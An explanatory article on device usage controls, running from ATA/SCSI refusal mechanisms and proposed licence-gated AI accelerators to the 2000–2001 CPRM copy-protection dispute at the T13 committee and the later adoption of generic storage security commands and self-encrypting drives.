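# Usage Controls and Model Restrictions Built into AI Accelerators and Storage Devices

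## What it means for a device to control its own use

A usage control is a device function that limits what the holder can do with the device, under rules that someone else sets. DVD drives have had one since the 1990s, to stop people copying films. Engineers and policy researchers have since proposed usage controls for AI accelerators, which are processors, such as GPUs, built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Some proposals would make a chip slow down when it has no current licence. Others call for model restrictions, which are usage controls that limit which AI models a device will run, or which devices a model will run on.

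In all of these controls, the device compares a request with a rule, then either does the work or returns an error. The parts that do this are old, and they also protect laptop owners from thieves. They are mostly uncontroversial, but people disagree about who should write the rule.

### How a device refuses a request

A computer cannot directly access the surface on which its disk drive records data. It can only send the drive commands from an agreed set, called the interface, such as commands to read a block, write a block or report the drive's serial number. Two US standards committees maintain the older drive interfaces, T10 for SCSI and T13 for ATA. T13's *ATA/ATAPI Command Set* (2013), a working draft of the standard's third version, gives the makers of computers, drives and software a common set of commands to build to. American national standards are voluntary, so a drive can lack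 a command that the standard contains, and it can have others that appear in no standard.

A device that "refuses" a command does nothing more than return an error. For example, a locked drive responds to a read command with an error instead of the data. In ATA, that error is "command aborted". SCSI drives return more detail. T10's *SCSI Additional Sense Data* describes a two-byte reply, with one byte for the error and one to narrow it down. The same list of codes covers lamp failures, jammed document feeders and "insufficient permission", so refusals and breakdowns reach the computer through the same channel.

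The drive's firmware makes the comparison. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. Owners may rarely or never update it, so a rule in firmware tends to last as long as the device. Wiping the disk or reinstalling the operating system does not remove the rule.

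Anyone who can replace the firmware can replace the rule, so makers usually sign the firmware. A signature is a short code that the maker computes from the firmware file using a secret number, the private key. The drive uses the matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. If even one byte of the file changes, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly compute a new signature that passes. The same method works for any message sent to a device, including a permission that expires on a set date.

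The drive cannot check the public key itself in this way, or the circuit that does the checking. They form the root of trust, the key and circuitry in a chip on which its other security checks depend. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* gives two definitions. The longer one describes highly reliable components that perform specific security functions. The shorter one, "A starting point that is implicitly trusted", is the better warning because no further check stands behind the root of trust. NIST's project page *Roots of Trust* explains why the job should not be left to ordinary software, which depends on every layer beneath it, so a flaw in any layer can undo the protection. Attackers have nonetheless broken such chains of checks on ordinary PCs, and a breach at one motherboard maker exposed private signing keys.

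Accelerators already have these parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia fuses keys onto its H100 data-centre GPU at manufacture, and that the chip verifies signed firmware when it starts.

### What someone far away can learn about a device

An office computer can check whether an attached drive is locked by sending it a command, but a distant hospital, film studio or regulator may need to know whether a device still runs the firmware that contains the rule. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues divide the work among three roles. The device, called the attester, measures its own software and signs the result. A verifier compares the measurements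 with known-good values, and a relying party uses the verifier's verdict to decide what to do, such as whether to send a patient's records. The device measures its software in layers, with read-only code measuring the program that starts the machine, that program measuring the operating system, and so on. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the manufacturer vouches for it, and Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust". They also distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Attestation provides evidence of trustworthiness by establishing that a drive runs a particular version of its firmware, but it can't establish whether that version does anything the drive's owner would object to.

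A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator. Cloud companies use it to run customers' software without being able to read the customers' data (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Together with attestation, it can also enforce a model restriction. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sells devices containing an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only to a protected environment that passes attestation. The manufacturer wants to keep certain people from seeing the model, including "potentially the customer themselves". But researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a well-known trusted execution environment, and Ansari treats its history as cautionary. O'Gara and colleagues add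 that today's trusted execution environments are not designed to be physically secure against an untrusted operator.

### What counts as a usage control

A usage control restricts the person who holds the device. Many devices refuse requests without controlling their owners. For example, a fully encrypted drive that requires the owner's passphrase shuts out thieves under a rule the owner chose. The holder of a device may not be its owner. An employer that locks down a staff laptop restricts the employee but serves its own interests as the laptop's owner. Most of the controversy concerns devices that restrict the people who bought them.

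Export limits also differ from usage controls. US rules use performance thresholds to define which AI chips sellers may not freely ship to certain countries. A maker can respond with a slower chip. That chip doesn't block any use, but its maximum performance is lower for every buyer, and no later message will change it. Ansari contrasts such one-time limits at the point of sale with remote disablement, which would let an authority keep enforcing a rule for as long as the chip works. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a chip, whereas the licence in a usage control is a signed message that the chip reads and that permits it to work for a set time or amount of computation.

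Cloud providers can also restrict customers by suspending an account, allocating fewer accelerators or declining to deploy a model, and Ansari reports that such measures are widely used. But the provider is controlling its own machines, which the customer never holds. It can no longer restrict a customer who moves to a provider in another country or buys hardware. Export controls have a similar gap because they include no way to check where a chip goes or what it does after the sale. Ansari bases the case for hardware controls on this gap.

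### Four questions to ask of any control

Whether a control works, and whether an owner could reasonably accept it, depends on details that a phrase like "on-chip enforcement" leaves out. Four questions cover most of them.

1. What can the device observe? A drive receives block numbers and bytes. Whether the bytes are a pirated film or a wedding video is not something it can read off the request, unless somebody has marked the data. An accelerator can count operations and memory transfers, which are some distance from the purpose of a computation. Secure circuitry does not close this gap. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, a cryptographic module may process its input perfectly and still give an untrustworthy output, because someone corrupted the input.

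2. Who holds the key? This means the password that opens the lock or the private key that signs valid permissions. It might belong to the owner, the maker, a trade body or a government. Some proposals for AI chips would split it, so that a majority of a group of governments has to approve.

3. Can the owner see the control and switch it off? The two halves come apart, because an owner may know all about a control and have no power over it. Current AI chips have performance counters that record operations and data movement, and users can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues want "secure meters" that would record much the same quantities with the reset out of the user's reach.

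4. What happens when it fails? A control can fail open, so that the forbidden thing goes ahead, or fail closed, so that permitted work stops. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways for an attestation to fail: the verifier may reject the evidence, the relying party may reject the verdict, or the verifier may be unreachable. In the last of these there may be nothing wrong with the device at all.

False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an error rate too small to matter on one chip can disrupt a cluster of thousands. As a hypothetical example, if each chip raised one false alarm in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. One long training run can occupy the whole cluster, so any of those alarms might interrupt the run.

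### Three devices that say no

The first example is a drive locked with its owner's password. T13 requires makers to ship drives with this feature disabled. Setting a user password activates it, and from the next power-up the drive denies all access to the stored data until it receives that password. After five wrong attempts, it rejects further ones until a reset. The drive only has to check whether two passwords match. The computer can read from the drive whether the lock is on, and an owner who has the password can remove it.

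A drive can also have a master password, meant for administrators and for people who forget the user password. A factory-installed master password may already be valid when the drive arrives, and T13 leaves its value to the manufacturer. Whoever sets the user password chooses between two levels. At "High", either password unlocks the drive. At "Maximum", the master password can only erase it, so an owner who loses the user password can still use the drive but loses the data. When a private buyer sets both passwords, the lock is plainly the owner's control, but when a company keeps both and hands the drive to a contractor, the same firmware imposes a usage control on the contractor.

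A DVD drive does not copy films itself, so it restricts copying by withholding readable data. SCSI has one error code for an attempt to read a scrambled sector without authentication and another for a disc whose region code does not match the drive's. The drive can detect the marks on the disc and whether the software has authenticated itself, but not whether the data is being copied. The keys come from the body that licenses the scheme to makers of drives and players. The owner can see the error message but has no password to override it. The region check can also block lawfully bought discs. If someone moves abroad with their discs, a new drive may refuse to play them. T13 later rejected commands meant to support copy protection on ordinary hard drives, after a public dispute.

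No AI accelerator needs a government licence to compute, but there is a fairly detailed design for one that would. The chip would check a signed licence against the issuer's public key, held in memory that the owner cannot alter. It would track elapsed time or the amount of computation, and slow down or stop when the licence ran out. Ansari reports that in a version from RAND, a US research organisation, the GPU would drop to 1% of its computational performance. The owner would know about the control but, by design, be unable to switch it off. O'Gara and colleagues write that chip security has historically protected users from outsiders, whereas here "the users themselves could be attackers". An outage at the issuer could stop an honest owner's work, and someone who defeated the check could compute without limit.

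A locked drive and a licensed GPU have much the same parts. Each has protected memory holding something to check against, a counter, and a gate that blocks the work when the check fails. The drive's owner can write to that memory, but the GPU's owner cannot. The timer that makes a licence expire also has a counterpart that serves the owner. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the system is healthy. Like the licence timer, it acts when a message does not arrive in time, but its purpose is to protect the device from malware that holds it to ransom by preventing reboots and updates.

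"Dual use" usually describes a technology with both civilian and military, or both helpful and harmful, applications. O'Gara and colleagues apply the term to AI itself because current systems have such general capabilities. A control can also be dual use, if the same function can serve a purpose its designers did not intend once a different party holds the key or writes a different rule. Even the password lock is dual use, since an intruder can lock out the owner of an unprotected drive by setting a password. T13 addressed this with a command that freezes the security settings, so that nobody can set or change a password until the drive resets.

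## The copy-protection commands that the hard-drive committee rejected

Content Protection for Recordable Media (CPRM) is an encryption scheme that lets a recording play from its original disc or card but not from a copy on another. IBM, Intel, Matsushita and Toshiba owned it through a joint company, 4C Entity. By 2000 it was in use on DVDs and SD memory cards, and its backers were asking the T13 committee to add commands for it to ATA, the interface that PC hard drives used.

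T13 never adopted those commands. In April 2001 it also rejected a substitute, a set of eight commands with no fixed meaning. Its author called it neutral, but some critics thought it was disguised copy protection. Two of CPRM's best-known opponents, John Gilmore and Andre Hedrick, disagreed about whether the substitute was a threat.

### How CPRM ties a file to a drive

A CPRM drive leaves the factory with a Media Key Block and a unique number, both of which an ordinary drive lacks. The Media Key Block is a table of about a megabyte in a read-only area that users do not normally reach. The number is stored in a separate hidden area. *Stealth plan puts copy protection into every hard drive*, the report by the British technology news site The Register that began the public dispute in December 2000, describes both.

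The table uses broadcast encryption. Every licensed player, whether software or a standalone device, has its own set of secret keys. The table contains many encrypted copies of one master key, and each licensed player can decrypt at least one of them. Jeffrey Lotspiech, an IBM researcher, gave the table's size as 16 columns by some 3,000 rows, or about 48,000 entries. If somebody extracts a player's keys and publishes them, the licensing company can issue new tables on which those keys no longer work.

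The player combines the master key with the drive's number to get the key that protects a film. If the owner copies the encrypted film to a second drive, every byte copies correctly. But the second drive has a different number, so a player that opens the copy computes the wrong key and gets noise. This is why Mike Ross, an IBM spokesman quoted in The Register's *CPRM on hard drives*, could say that owners were free to move, copy and even rename protected files.

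The drive in this scheme supplies a number that its owner cannot change. Licensed software, rather than the drive, recognises films and blocks copying. The licensing company controls the player keys, and the film's publisher decides what a licensed player may do. When The Register asked about backups, Ross replied that IBM could not "determine or guess what the content provider might permit".

T13's document register, *Documents Search*, lists the draft as "Copy Protection Feature proposal". The draft would have added a group of commands to ATA so that software could use the scheme on a hard drive. Documents that circulated in the committee gave a licence fee of 2 to 17 cents a device.

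### The objections of December 2000

IBM told The Register that, if T13 adopted the commands, copy protection would be in every industry-standard hard disk by the following summer. Much of the alarm that followed was about backups. When a disk fails, its owner restores the backup to a new drive, which has a different number. According to The Register, restoring protected files would require authentication with a central server. PC makers faced the same problem because they copied one master disk onto large numbers of new machines every week, as did companies that spread their data over several drives. Ross conceded that these were good points and that the backers had not yet discussed them.

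IBM also argued that the commands were aimed at removable media and would be optional. The Register doubted the first claim because the draft changed the ATA command set, which hard disks use, but not ATAPI, the variant for removable media. That evidence is weakened by the fact that some removable devices also used ATA. Linux Today's *Committee to vote on controversial data copying standard* reports that the proposal's supporters named Zip drives and flash memory. Ross gave the critics better evidence by agreeing that a hard drive would "absolutely" benefit from the same commands.

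The commands would have been optional for manufacturers. Dave Anderson, the storage architect at the drive maker Seagate, pointed out that manufacturers had left parts of the SCSI command set unimplemented. The Register answered that they followed the simpler ATA standard much more closely. PC buyers would not have had the same choice, because they take whatever drive is in the machine.

*T.13 hoses down CPRM fears* (Webster, 2001) reports that computer users called for boycotts of CPRM hardware and that some free-software developers talked of boycotting IBM's Linux projects. Lotspiech thought the press had got it wrong. *Content Protection for Recordable Media* (Brown, 2001) quotes the notice for a seminar in which Lotspiech complained of "Orwellian" images of a Big Brother chip.

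### Hedrick's command to lock CPRM off

Andre Hedrick, who maintained Linux's support for ATA drives and sat on T13, opposed CPRM before the press reports appeared. He told other Linux developers in *CPRM copy protection for ATA drives* (Hedrick, 2000) that his objections at the December meeting had helped to postpone adoption for 60 days. He also backed Microsoft's alternative, a command that would only report a serial number. He planned a filter that would make Linux block CPRM commands unless the user allowed them.

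On 30 December Hedrick sent the committee a compromise. *Set Features CPRM Lock, Proposal* (Hedrick, 2001) describes two commands that every drive with CPRM would have had to include. Any computer could send the first command with a 32-bit passcode (about 4.3 billion possibilities). The drive would then return an abort error to any request to activate copy protection until the user supplied the passcode. The second command would lock copy protection on. Hedrick reserved it for machines not controlled by a separate computer, and The Register gave digital TV recorders as an example. The drive would also report whether it had the lock and whether the lock was set.

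Hedrick wanted to stop programs, such as those that arrive with a web page, from starting a CPRM operation without the user's consent. Linux Journal's *"Linux IDE Guy" Wants Option to Disable CPRM* compares this to how Linux already switched off the serial number in Intel's processors so that applications could not read it. Hedrick also warned that a hostile employee or intruder might use the feature to encrypt data that a business could not work without.

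The lock would have let owners see CPRM and switch it off, which few usage controls allow. Hedrick offered it to the studios as a way to keep protected content off any drive with the feature disabled, and concluded that "Everybody wins". Owners would therefore have had to choose between accepting the control and going without the content. Gilmore seems to have accepted that kind of bargain in principle. When the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest asked what was wrong with customers buying special hardware to watch protected programmes, Gilmore (2001) answered in *What's Wrong With Content Protection* that nothing was wrong with letting people "optionally choose" such products. How free that choice is depends on whether the same films stay on sale in some other form.

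Hedrick needed a two-thirds majority in a roll-call vote to add the lock to the standard. He promised to withdraw the lock proposal if CPRM was dropped, which happened within two months.

### IBM withdraws, and Stevens offers eight empty commands

According to Hedrick, the committee rejected the first CPRM draft outright in October 2000, and a later version was "stripped down" until it was almost purely technical. A further revision became public on 22 January 2001. Webster (2001) reports in *IBM withdraws CPRM for hard drives proposal* that this revision applied only to removable media and no longer mentioned CPRM by name. Many people expected it to pass, but IBM withdrew it at the February meeting in Texas before any vote.

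Nobody can know how that vote would have gone. One person who reported on the meeting for Slashdot, a technology discussion site, thought the committee would have rejected the draft because its members knew how angry the public was.

At the same meeting, Curtis Stevens of Phoenix Technologies, which writes start-up software for PCs, introduced a "Proposal to Support Generic Functionality". Stevens wanted to set aside a fixed group of command codes and let each maker decide what they did. These generic commands would be part of the interface standard, but the messages they carried would be defined outside it, whereas an ordinary ATA command such as "read a block" has the same meaning on every drive.

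Computerworld's *IBM, Intel push for encryption standard* and *Standards group dumps storage protection proposal* (2001) outline the proposal. A drive maker could assign up to eight commands, for example to stream video or protect content. Because the same eight codes might mean different things on different drives, each drive would also carry a globally unique identifier (GUID), a long number that identified the codes' function. Software would read the GUID first and should send the codes only if it recognised the number.

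The maker would choose the identifier, with no central office assigning numbers. The Slashdot observer explained that the identifier was so long so that a maker could pick one at random without worrying about a clash. Such identifiers usually have 128 bits. If makers picked a million of them at random, the chance that any two would match would be less than one in a trillion trillion.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group that had joined T13 to fight copy protection, read the identifier differently. EFF's *Standards Committee Rejects Hard Drive Copy Prevention Scheme* (2001) describes it as enabling technologies that "tether computer files to a specific hard drive". A number that names a function can't tie files to one drive by itself, because it is the same on every drive that has the function. EFF was right only indirectly, because the eight commands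 could have given software access to a second number that did differ from drive to drive.

Stevens could point out that makers had no good way to share command codes, which Computerworld reported had caused trouble in the past. But IBM immediately moved its support from CPRM to the new proposal, and Gilmore and other critics called the proposal a red herring. T13's *Documents* shows that the committee then put the proposal to its members in a letter ballot.

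### Why eight votes to seven was a defeat

Each member organisation of T13 had one vote. Anyone could attend meetings and speak, but to vote, an organisation had to attend one meeting first and pay $800 a year. So the people deciding what PC drives would do were mostly engineers from companies that made drives, chips and computers. T13 published the result on 2 April 2001, and The Register's *Son of CPRM fails ATA committee vote* includes the roll call.

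| Vote | Organisations |
|---|---|
| For (8) | IBM, Toshiba, Hitachi, Iomega, Microsoft, Phoenix, Absolute Software, Circuit Assembly |
| Against (7) | Apple, Adaptec, ST Micro, Western Digital, Maxtor, LSI Logic, Hale Landis (an independent consultant) |
| Abstained (3) | Fujitsu, Marvell, QLogic |
| No ballot (3 named) | CMD, Pacific Digital, Dell |

A company's vote did not necessarily reflect its view of copy protection. IBM and Toshiba, the two CPRM owners with a vote, were both in favour. Microsoft also voted in favour, although it had reportedly opposed CPRM fiercely and had written the rival proposal that Hedrick liked. Among the other drive makers, Hitachi voted in favour, Western Digital and Maxtor voted against, and Fujitsu abstained. Hedrick could not vote because he had changed jobs.

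The sources disagree about the count, but The Register's version, eight in favour and seven against, is the better one. It names every voter on each side, and its figures make 22 members. *Minutes of 29th T13 Working Group and Plenary Meetings at Irvine, CA* (Evans and McLean, 2001) gives the same membership for T13's previous meeting, in April. Computerworld reported a vote of "8-7 against", with four abstentions and four absentees, which would make 23 members. The Register refers to four organisations that failed to vote but names only three. The fourth may be Seagate or EFF, since both appear on T13's membership list in June 2001 and neither is in the roll call.

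The proposal won 8 of 15 votes, or 53%, which is a simple majority. It needed two-thirds, but it is hard to establish what total that fraction applied to. The Register took it to mean two-thirds of all eligible organisations. With 22 members, that required 15 votes, and the proposal's 8 votes came to 36% of the membership.

T10, the SCSI committee, belonged to the same parent body as T13 but applied its two-thirds rule differently a month later. *Minutes of T10 Plenary Meeting #43* (Weber and Lohmeyer, 2001) records a motion that passed with 27 votes for, none against and 19 members absent. Those 27 votes came from 59% of the 46 members, so the rule can't have required two-thirds of the whole membership. Another motion at the same meeting failed with 21 votes for and 1 against, although 95% of the yes and no votes were in favor. Both results would fit a rule that required two-thirds of the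 yes and no votes and also the support of at least half the membership. T13 used the half-membership test in June 2001, when a motion about patents failed with eight votes for and none against.

By that calculation, Stevens needed two-thirds of the 15 votes cast for or against, which is 10, and votes from half of the 22 members, which is 11. T13 may have counted postal ballots by some other formula, but eight votes were too few under any of these formulas.

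### What drives could already do

A scheme like CPRM needs an identifier for each drive, space to store the scheme's own data, and a way for software to access both. ATA drives already had a version of each.

Hard drives already reported a serial number to any computer that requested it. Hedrick said in a Slashdot interview that Microsoft's proposed serial-number command would only repeat part of that report. In June 1996, T13 had also added two proposals to the ATA-4 draft. One was for a protected area, a part of the disk normally hidden from the operating system, and the other was on vendor-specific commands. These are codes that the standard lets manufacturers use as they like, often without publishing what the codes do.

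Together, these parts did not provide strong copy protection. A plain serial number is not secret, and Hedrick estimated that he could disable Microsoft's command in half an hour. CPRM's key table and licensed players would have made evasion much harder, but a maker could have built those into a drive and reached them through its own private commands without asking T13. It would have needed agreement from others only to get its competitors to use the same codes.

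### Gilmore's case that the neutral command was a cover

Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, argued about who wanted an empty command and why, not about the proposal's text. The Register's *Gilmore, Hedrick differ on anti-CPRM gameplan* quotes him as finding "nothing controversial in this new proposal".

His premise was that a powerful group of drive makers, computer companies, and film and record companies wanted copy protection in drives. The record supports this at least for the technology companies. Two owners of CPRM voted for the substitute, which IBM had publicly said it now backed.

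He then argued that these companies needed a standards committee, because if they agreed in a "smoke-filled room" on specifications that shut others out, they would have to pretend to be writing a standard. He was probably thinking of competition law, under which private agreements between rivals attract scrutiny. T13's antitrust guidelines barred discussion of prices and unannounced products at its meetings. This part of his argument is too strong, because the owners of CPRM had already put it on DVDs and SD cards under private licences. But a standard would have given them wider reach. A company that sells protected films wants its software to work with every make of drive, and a T13 standard is the easiest way to achieve that.

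Gilmore concluded from this that the generic text was a way to get the committee's help without a vote on copy protection, and that it would give members "plausible deniability". T13's register is consistent with his conclusion. It lists an earlier document by Stevens, "Alternate content protection proposal", numbered three places before the generic proposal. The title shows that Stevens was working on the subject, though it can't establish that one text grew out of the other.

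Hedrick (2001), in *Open Letter to NCITS T13 on Access Control*, quotes Stevens as saying that the proposal was meant to take the legal issues of standardising copy protection away from T13 and "place it back on the device vendors". Gilmore described the same transfer of responsibility but saw it as a trick, while Stevens considered it a reasonable way to keep a technical committee out of a fight about copyright.

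Gilmore's one technical argument was that if the commands were really meant to be generic, the proposal would have let a drive carry more than one custom function. This is a fair criticism of the design but not much evidence of motive, because a simple first draft would have the same limit.

So Gilmore was probably right that copy protection was a large part of the reason for the proposal. But rejecting it would not necessarily keep copy protection out of drives. Later in the same exchange, in a message Hedrick also quotes, Stevens wrote that he saw no difference between using an identifier in the vendor-specific area and using it in the area he proposed. Makers could use either area without bringing their plans to the committee. He thought the proposal's only significant addition was a set of codes that makers could reuse without a "secret society" to set the rules.

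If Stevens was right about that, the no votes withheld an important convenience. Without common codes, copy protection's backers would have to negotiate with each drive maker in turn, so the refusal made CPRM on hard drives more expensive and slower to arrive, but not impossible. EFF made a similarly limited claim. Its manager John Marttila was relieved that T13 had "for now" chosen not to help, but he did not think the fight was over.

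### Hedrick's case that a refusal would hide the function

Hedrick disliked CPRM as much as Gilmore did, but he thought T13 had less power than Gilmore believed. T13 set the minimum that drives needed to work together, and manufacturers did as they pleased beyond that. The vendor-specific commands show that he was right about this.

He also predicted that makers who wanted copy protection would use those commands if the committee turned them away. That was possible, but there were reasons to doubt it. CPRM's backers endured four months of public abuse at T13, which suggests that they saw private commands as a poor second choice. A maker caught adding copy protection in secret would also have faced the boycotts that users had already threatened. The prediction is hard to check even now, because undocumented commands leave little public trace.

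Hedrick mainly argued that a visible function is better for owners than a hidden one. "If you know it's there, you're empowered," he told The Register. Under the Stevens proposal, an operating system could monitor the eight known codes and read the identifier to find out what they did. If drives used private commands instead, somebody would first have to discover them, drive by drive. He also feared that the law might treat attempts to break them as a crime.

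An owner might have learned from the identifier that a drive had some extra function, but not what it was. A random number is meaningless until its maker explains it, and the published accounts of the proposal mention no requirement to do so. Knowing that the function existed would still have helped a little, since software could block all eight codes to be safe, but the owner would then have lost whatever else the codes did, such as smoother video.

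Hedrick also threatened to give away a filter that would let any operating system reject commands it did not support. The Register pointed out that makers who hid copy protection in private commands would then lose the Linux market. If such a filter worked, owners could have blocked hidden commands as well and would have had less need for a visible one, which weakens Hedrick's argument for his first plan.

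An operating system can block eight known codes by checking each command against a short list, but to block unknown ones it has to reject everything outside the standard, including private commands that makers use to speed up their drives. The Register reported that hunting for CPRM with such a filter would permanently slow down any system that used it. Hedrick's preference for a visible command makes most sense in light of this slowdown, since owners could defend themselves either way but would lose much less performance if they knew which codes to block.

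A filter also cannot make a protected film play, and it helps only people who control their operating system. Linux users could install one, but Windows users would have had to wait for Microsoft to provide one.

Hedrick was never enthusiastic about the Stevens proposal. He wrote to Stevens that the reusable codes were the "one and only reason" he had to consider voting yes, and that without CPRM in the background it would have been an easy yes. Like Gilmore, he judged the text differently because of who was likely to use it first. After the dispute over CPRM had died down, T13 adopted generic commands for security functions.

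## The general security commands that storage standards adopted

In June 2004, three years after T13 rejected Stevens's eight undefined commands, T10, the SCSI committee, received a similar request. Gerry Houlder, an engineer at the drive maker Seagate, proposed two commands for the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry body that writes specifications for security hardware. TRUSTED SEND would carry an instruction to a drive, and TRUSTED RECEIVE would fetch the result. Houlder's *SPC-3 Security Commands proposal* (2004) marks the contents of both as "restricted", meaning they had to follow the TCG's definitions.

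These commands were generic, like the ones Stevens had wanted, but this time the committee agreed to them. ATA has matching commands, and so does NVMe, the interface that most new solid-state drives use.

### Two codes, with the details to follow

The TCG's storage group explained its plans to T10 in a conference call on 17 June. Seven of the thirteen participants worked for Seagate, and the others came from Agere, Fujitsu, IBM, Philips, Sony and Sun. In *Minutes*, Willett (2004) noted that the TCG was working with T10 and T13 because it had no affiliation with ANSI, the US standards body. The TCG wanted two command codes, with "no need to say WHY". This was probably a point about procedure, since a placeholder for later work needs little justification. But outsiders could not easily have found out why, because the TCG did not normally publish its drafts. TCG membership cost $4,000 or $15,000,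 while an organisation paid $800 to vote in T10.

When T10's working group discussed the proposal in July, some members thought it too detailed for that stage. Ralph Weber moved that T10 only name the two codes for the moment. The motion passed six to none, with four abstentions, according to Weber and Lohmeyer (2004), in *SCSI Commands, Architecture, & Protocol Working Group Meeting*.

The full committee voted on 15 July. Weber and Lohmeyer's *Minutes of T10 Plenary Meeting #62* (2004) records 19 votes for, 1 against, 9 abstentions and 12 members absent. No other technical proposal that day drew a vote against. The minutes do not identify the objector or give a reason.

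Those 19 votes came from 46% of T10's 41 members. A motion with about the same share had failed in 2001, apparently because it needed half the membership. This time an ordinary majority seems to have been enough, since Weber and Lohmeyer mark which votes in July 2004 needed two-thirds and did not mark this one.

Four days later, engineers from the TCG and both committees agreed to hold weekly calls and write matching commands for SCSI and ATA. In *Minutes*, Moorhead (2004) expected a first draft within ten months. T10 approved the finished text after eighteen months.

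### How SECURITY PROTOCOL IN and OUT work

Each command in the 2004 proposal was twelve bytes long. Four bytes gave the length of the message, and another four were "restricted", so the SCSI standard would not have defined their meaning. By September 2005, T10 had taken over defining the command's fields, as Houlder's *SPC-4 Security Commands proposal* (2005) shows. One field now held a protocol number, which tells the drive whose rules to use when reading the message.

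The approved version, Houlder's *SPC-4 Security Commands proposal* (2006), kept the protocol number but renamed the commands at the request of Paul Entzel of Quantum, a tape drive maker. Weber and Lohmeyer report in *SCSI Commands, Architecture, & Protocol Working Group Meeting* (2006) that the group chose SECURITY PROTOCOL OUT for messages to the device and SECURITY PROTOCOL IN for messages from it.

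The protocol number occupies one byte, so it has 256 possible values. T10 writes them in hexadecimal (base 16, marked with an "h"), from 00h to FFh. In Houlder's text, 00h is for queries about the device, 01h to 06h belong to the TCG, and manufacturers can use the sixteen values from F0h to FFh for private protocols. T10 reserved the other 233 for later use. The chosen protocol determines the meaning of two further bytes in the command.

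A computer can find out which security protocols an unfamiliar drive supports by sending SECURITY PROTOCOL IN with protocol 00h and zeros in the next two bytes. Every device that has this command must reply with the numbers of all the protocols it supports, in ascending order. A reply of 00h, 01h and F0h, for example, means that the drive supports a TCG protocol and a private one. In the September 2005 draft, 00h returned only a certificate of the drive's identity, in which the maker could mention supported protocols.

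The list improves on the identifier in Stevens's proposal. A drive can report many protocols, which resolves John Gilmore's one technical complaint, and most numbers belong to an organisation that an owner can look up. But an owner who finds F0h on the list is no better off than in 2001. Even a TCG number shows only who defined the protocol, not whether a program is using it to protect the owner's files or to keep something from the owner.

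Tape-drive engineers also influenced the design. In the 2004 proposal, a drive confirmed only that it had received an instruction, and the computer had to send the second command to learn the result. The tape group wanted protocols to be able to skip that step, and the approved text allows each protocol to require or omit it. On 12 January 2006, T10 adopted the commands by 32 votes to none. Weber and Lohmeyer's *Minutes of T10 Plenary Meeting #71* (2006) also records seven abstentions and six absences.

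### Who asked for a protocol number

The tape group had been designing two encryption commands of its own, but the revision history of T10's tape-encryption proposal shows that it switched to the new pair a week after the vote. Curtis Stevens, by then at Western Digital, had already suggested using the new commands to carry ATA's drive passwords over SCSI, and that use received the number EFh.

In April 2006 a working group of the engineering association IEEE applied for the Security Protocol value EEh for a protocol it was writing to authenticate USB sticks and other portable storage. Shimor (2006), in *Request for the reservation/assignment of Security Protocol value*, told T10 that the specification was not finished. IEEE approved it that December, according to an announcement that Metzger (2007) forwarded in *"IEEE 1667" approved*. Weber and Stevens, as editors of the SCSI and ATA standards,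 had agreed on the value by email so that both interfaces would use the same one.

In June 2007 the memory-card maker SanDisk made the next request, which was for a usage control. It asked for the Security Protocol value EDh for TrustedFlash, a system that lets memory cards "protect, and control the usage of, the stored data". The list below comes from that application, Shimor's *Request for the reservation/assignment of Security Protocol value for TrustedFlash* (2007).

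| Protocol number | Use, or who defines it |
|---|---|
| 00h | Questions about the device, including its list of protocols |
| 01h–06h | Trusted Computing Group |
| 20h | Tape encryption |
| 21h | Configuration of encryption |
| EDh (requested) | TrustedFlash Forum |
| EEh | IEEE 1667, for portable storage |
| EFh | ATA drive passwords |
| F0h–FFh | Each manufacturer |

Later SCSI lists assign the number EDh to TrustedFlash on SD cards. This comes close to what Gilmore had warned of, a committee helping with copy protection without ever voting on it. T10 only had to assign a number, and SanDisk's application gave the reference for the specification as "TBD". But the number appears next to the system's name in a public list, which provides the visibility Andre Hedrick had wanted.

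### The same commands on other interfaces

T13 worked on the ATA version in parallel. Its document register lists "Assignments for Trusted Computing", credited to the TCG and Jim Hatfield of Seagate, which had reached its seventh revision by early 2006. ATA kept the names TRUSTED SEND and TRUSTED RECEIVE. Each command has two forms that move data by different methods, so the two commands use four command codes.

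ATA already had a narrower command of this kind. ATA-7, the previous version of the standard, includes an optional feature called Media Card Pass Through, which lets a card reader pass a memory card's own commands to it unchanged, so ATA does not need to define them. T13 had therefore agreed to carry messages defined by others, at least for memory cards, before it adopted the TCG's commands.

NVMe's two general security commands are Security Send and Security Receive. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Interface Interactions Specification* explains how to carry the TCG's messages over each interface, and it was still gaining protocol numbers in 2022. SD cards also gained two general security commands, which the SD Association's *TCG Storage in SD Memory cards* describes as "generic" and able to carry other security protocols.

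The TCG, or anyone else with a protocol number, can therefore write a protocol once and use it on almost any storage device. A company that wants copy protection no longer has to agree on private commands with each drive maker, though it would still have to persuade makers to build its protocol into their firmware.

### Self-encrypting drives

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) said it worked on storage because of theft, citing breaches involving lost or stolen drives and laws that required companies to report them. Seagate told customers that effective encryption could exempt them in the United States from having to disclose a breach.

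A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores with a key kept inside the drive. The owner sets a password, which the drive requires after each power-up before it will use the key. A thief who takes the drive apart finds only encrypted data. An ordinary ATA password may protect less, since a drive can block access to data it has not encrypted. The owner of a self-encrypting drive can also wipe it almost instantly by having it replace the key.

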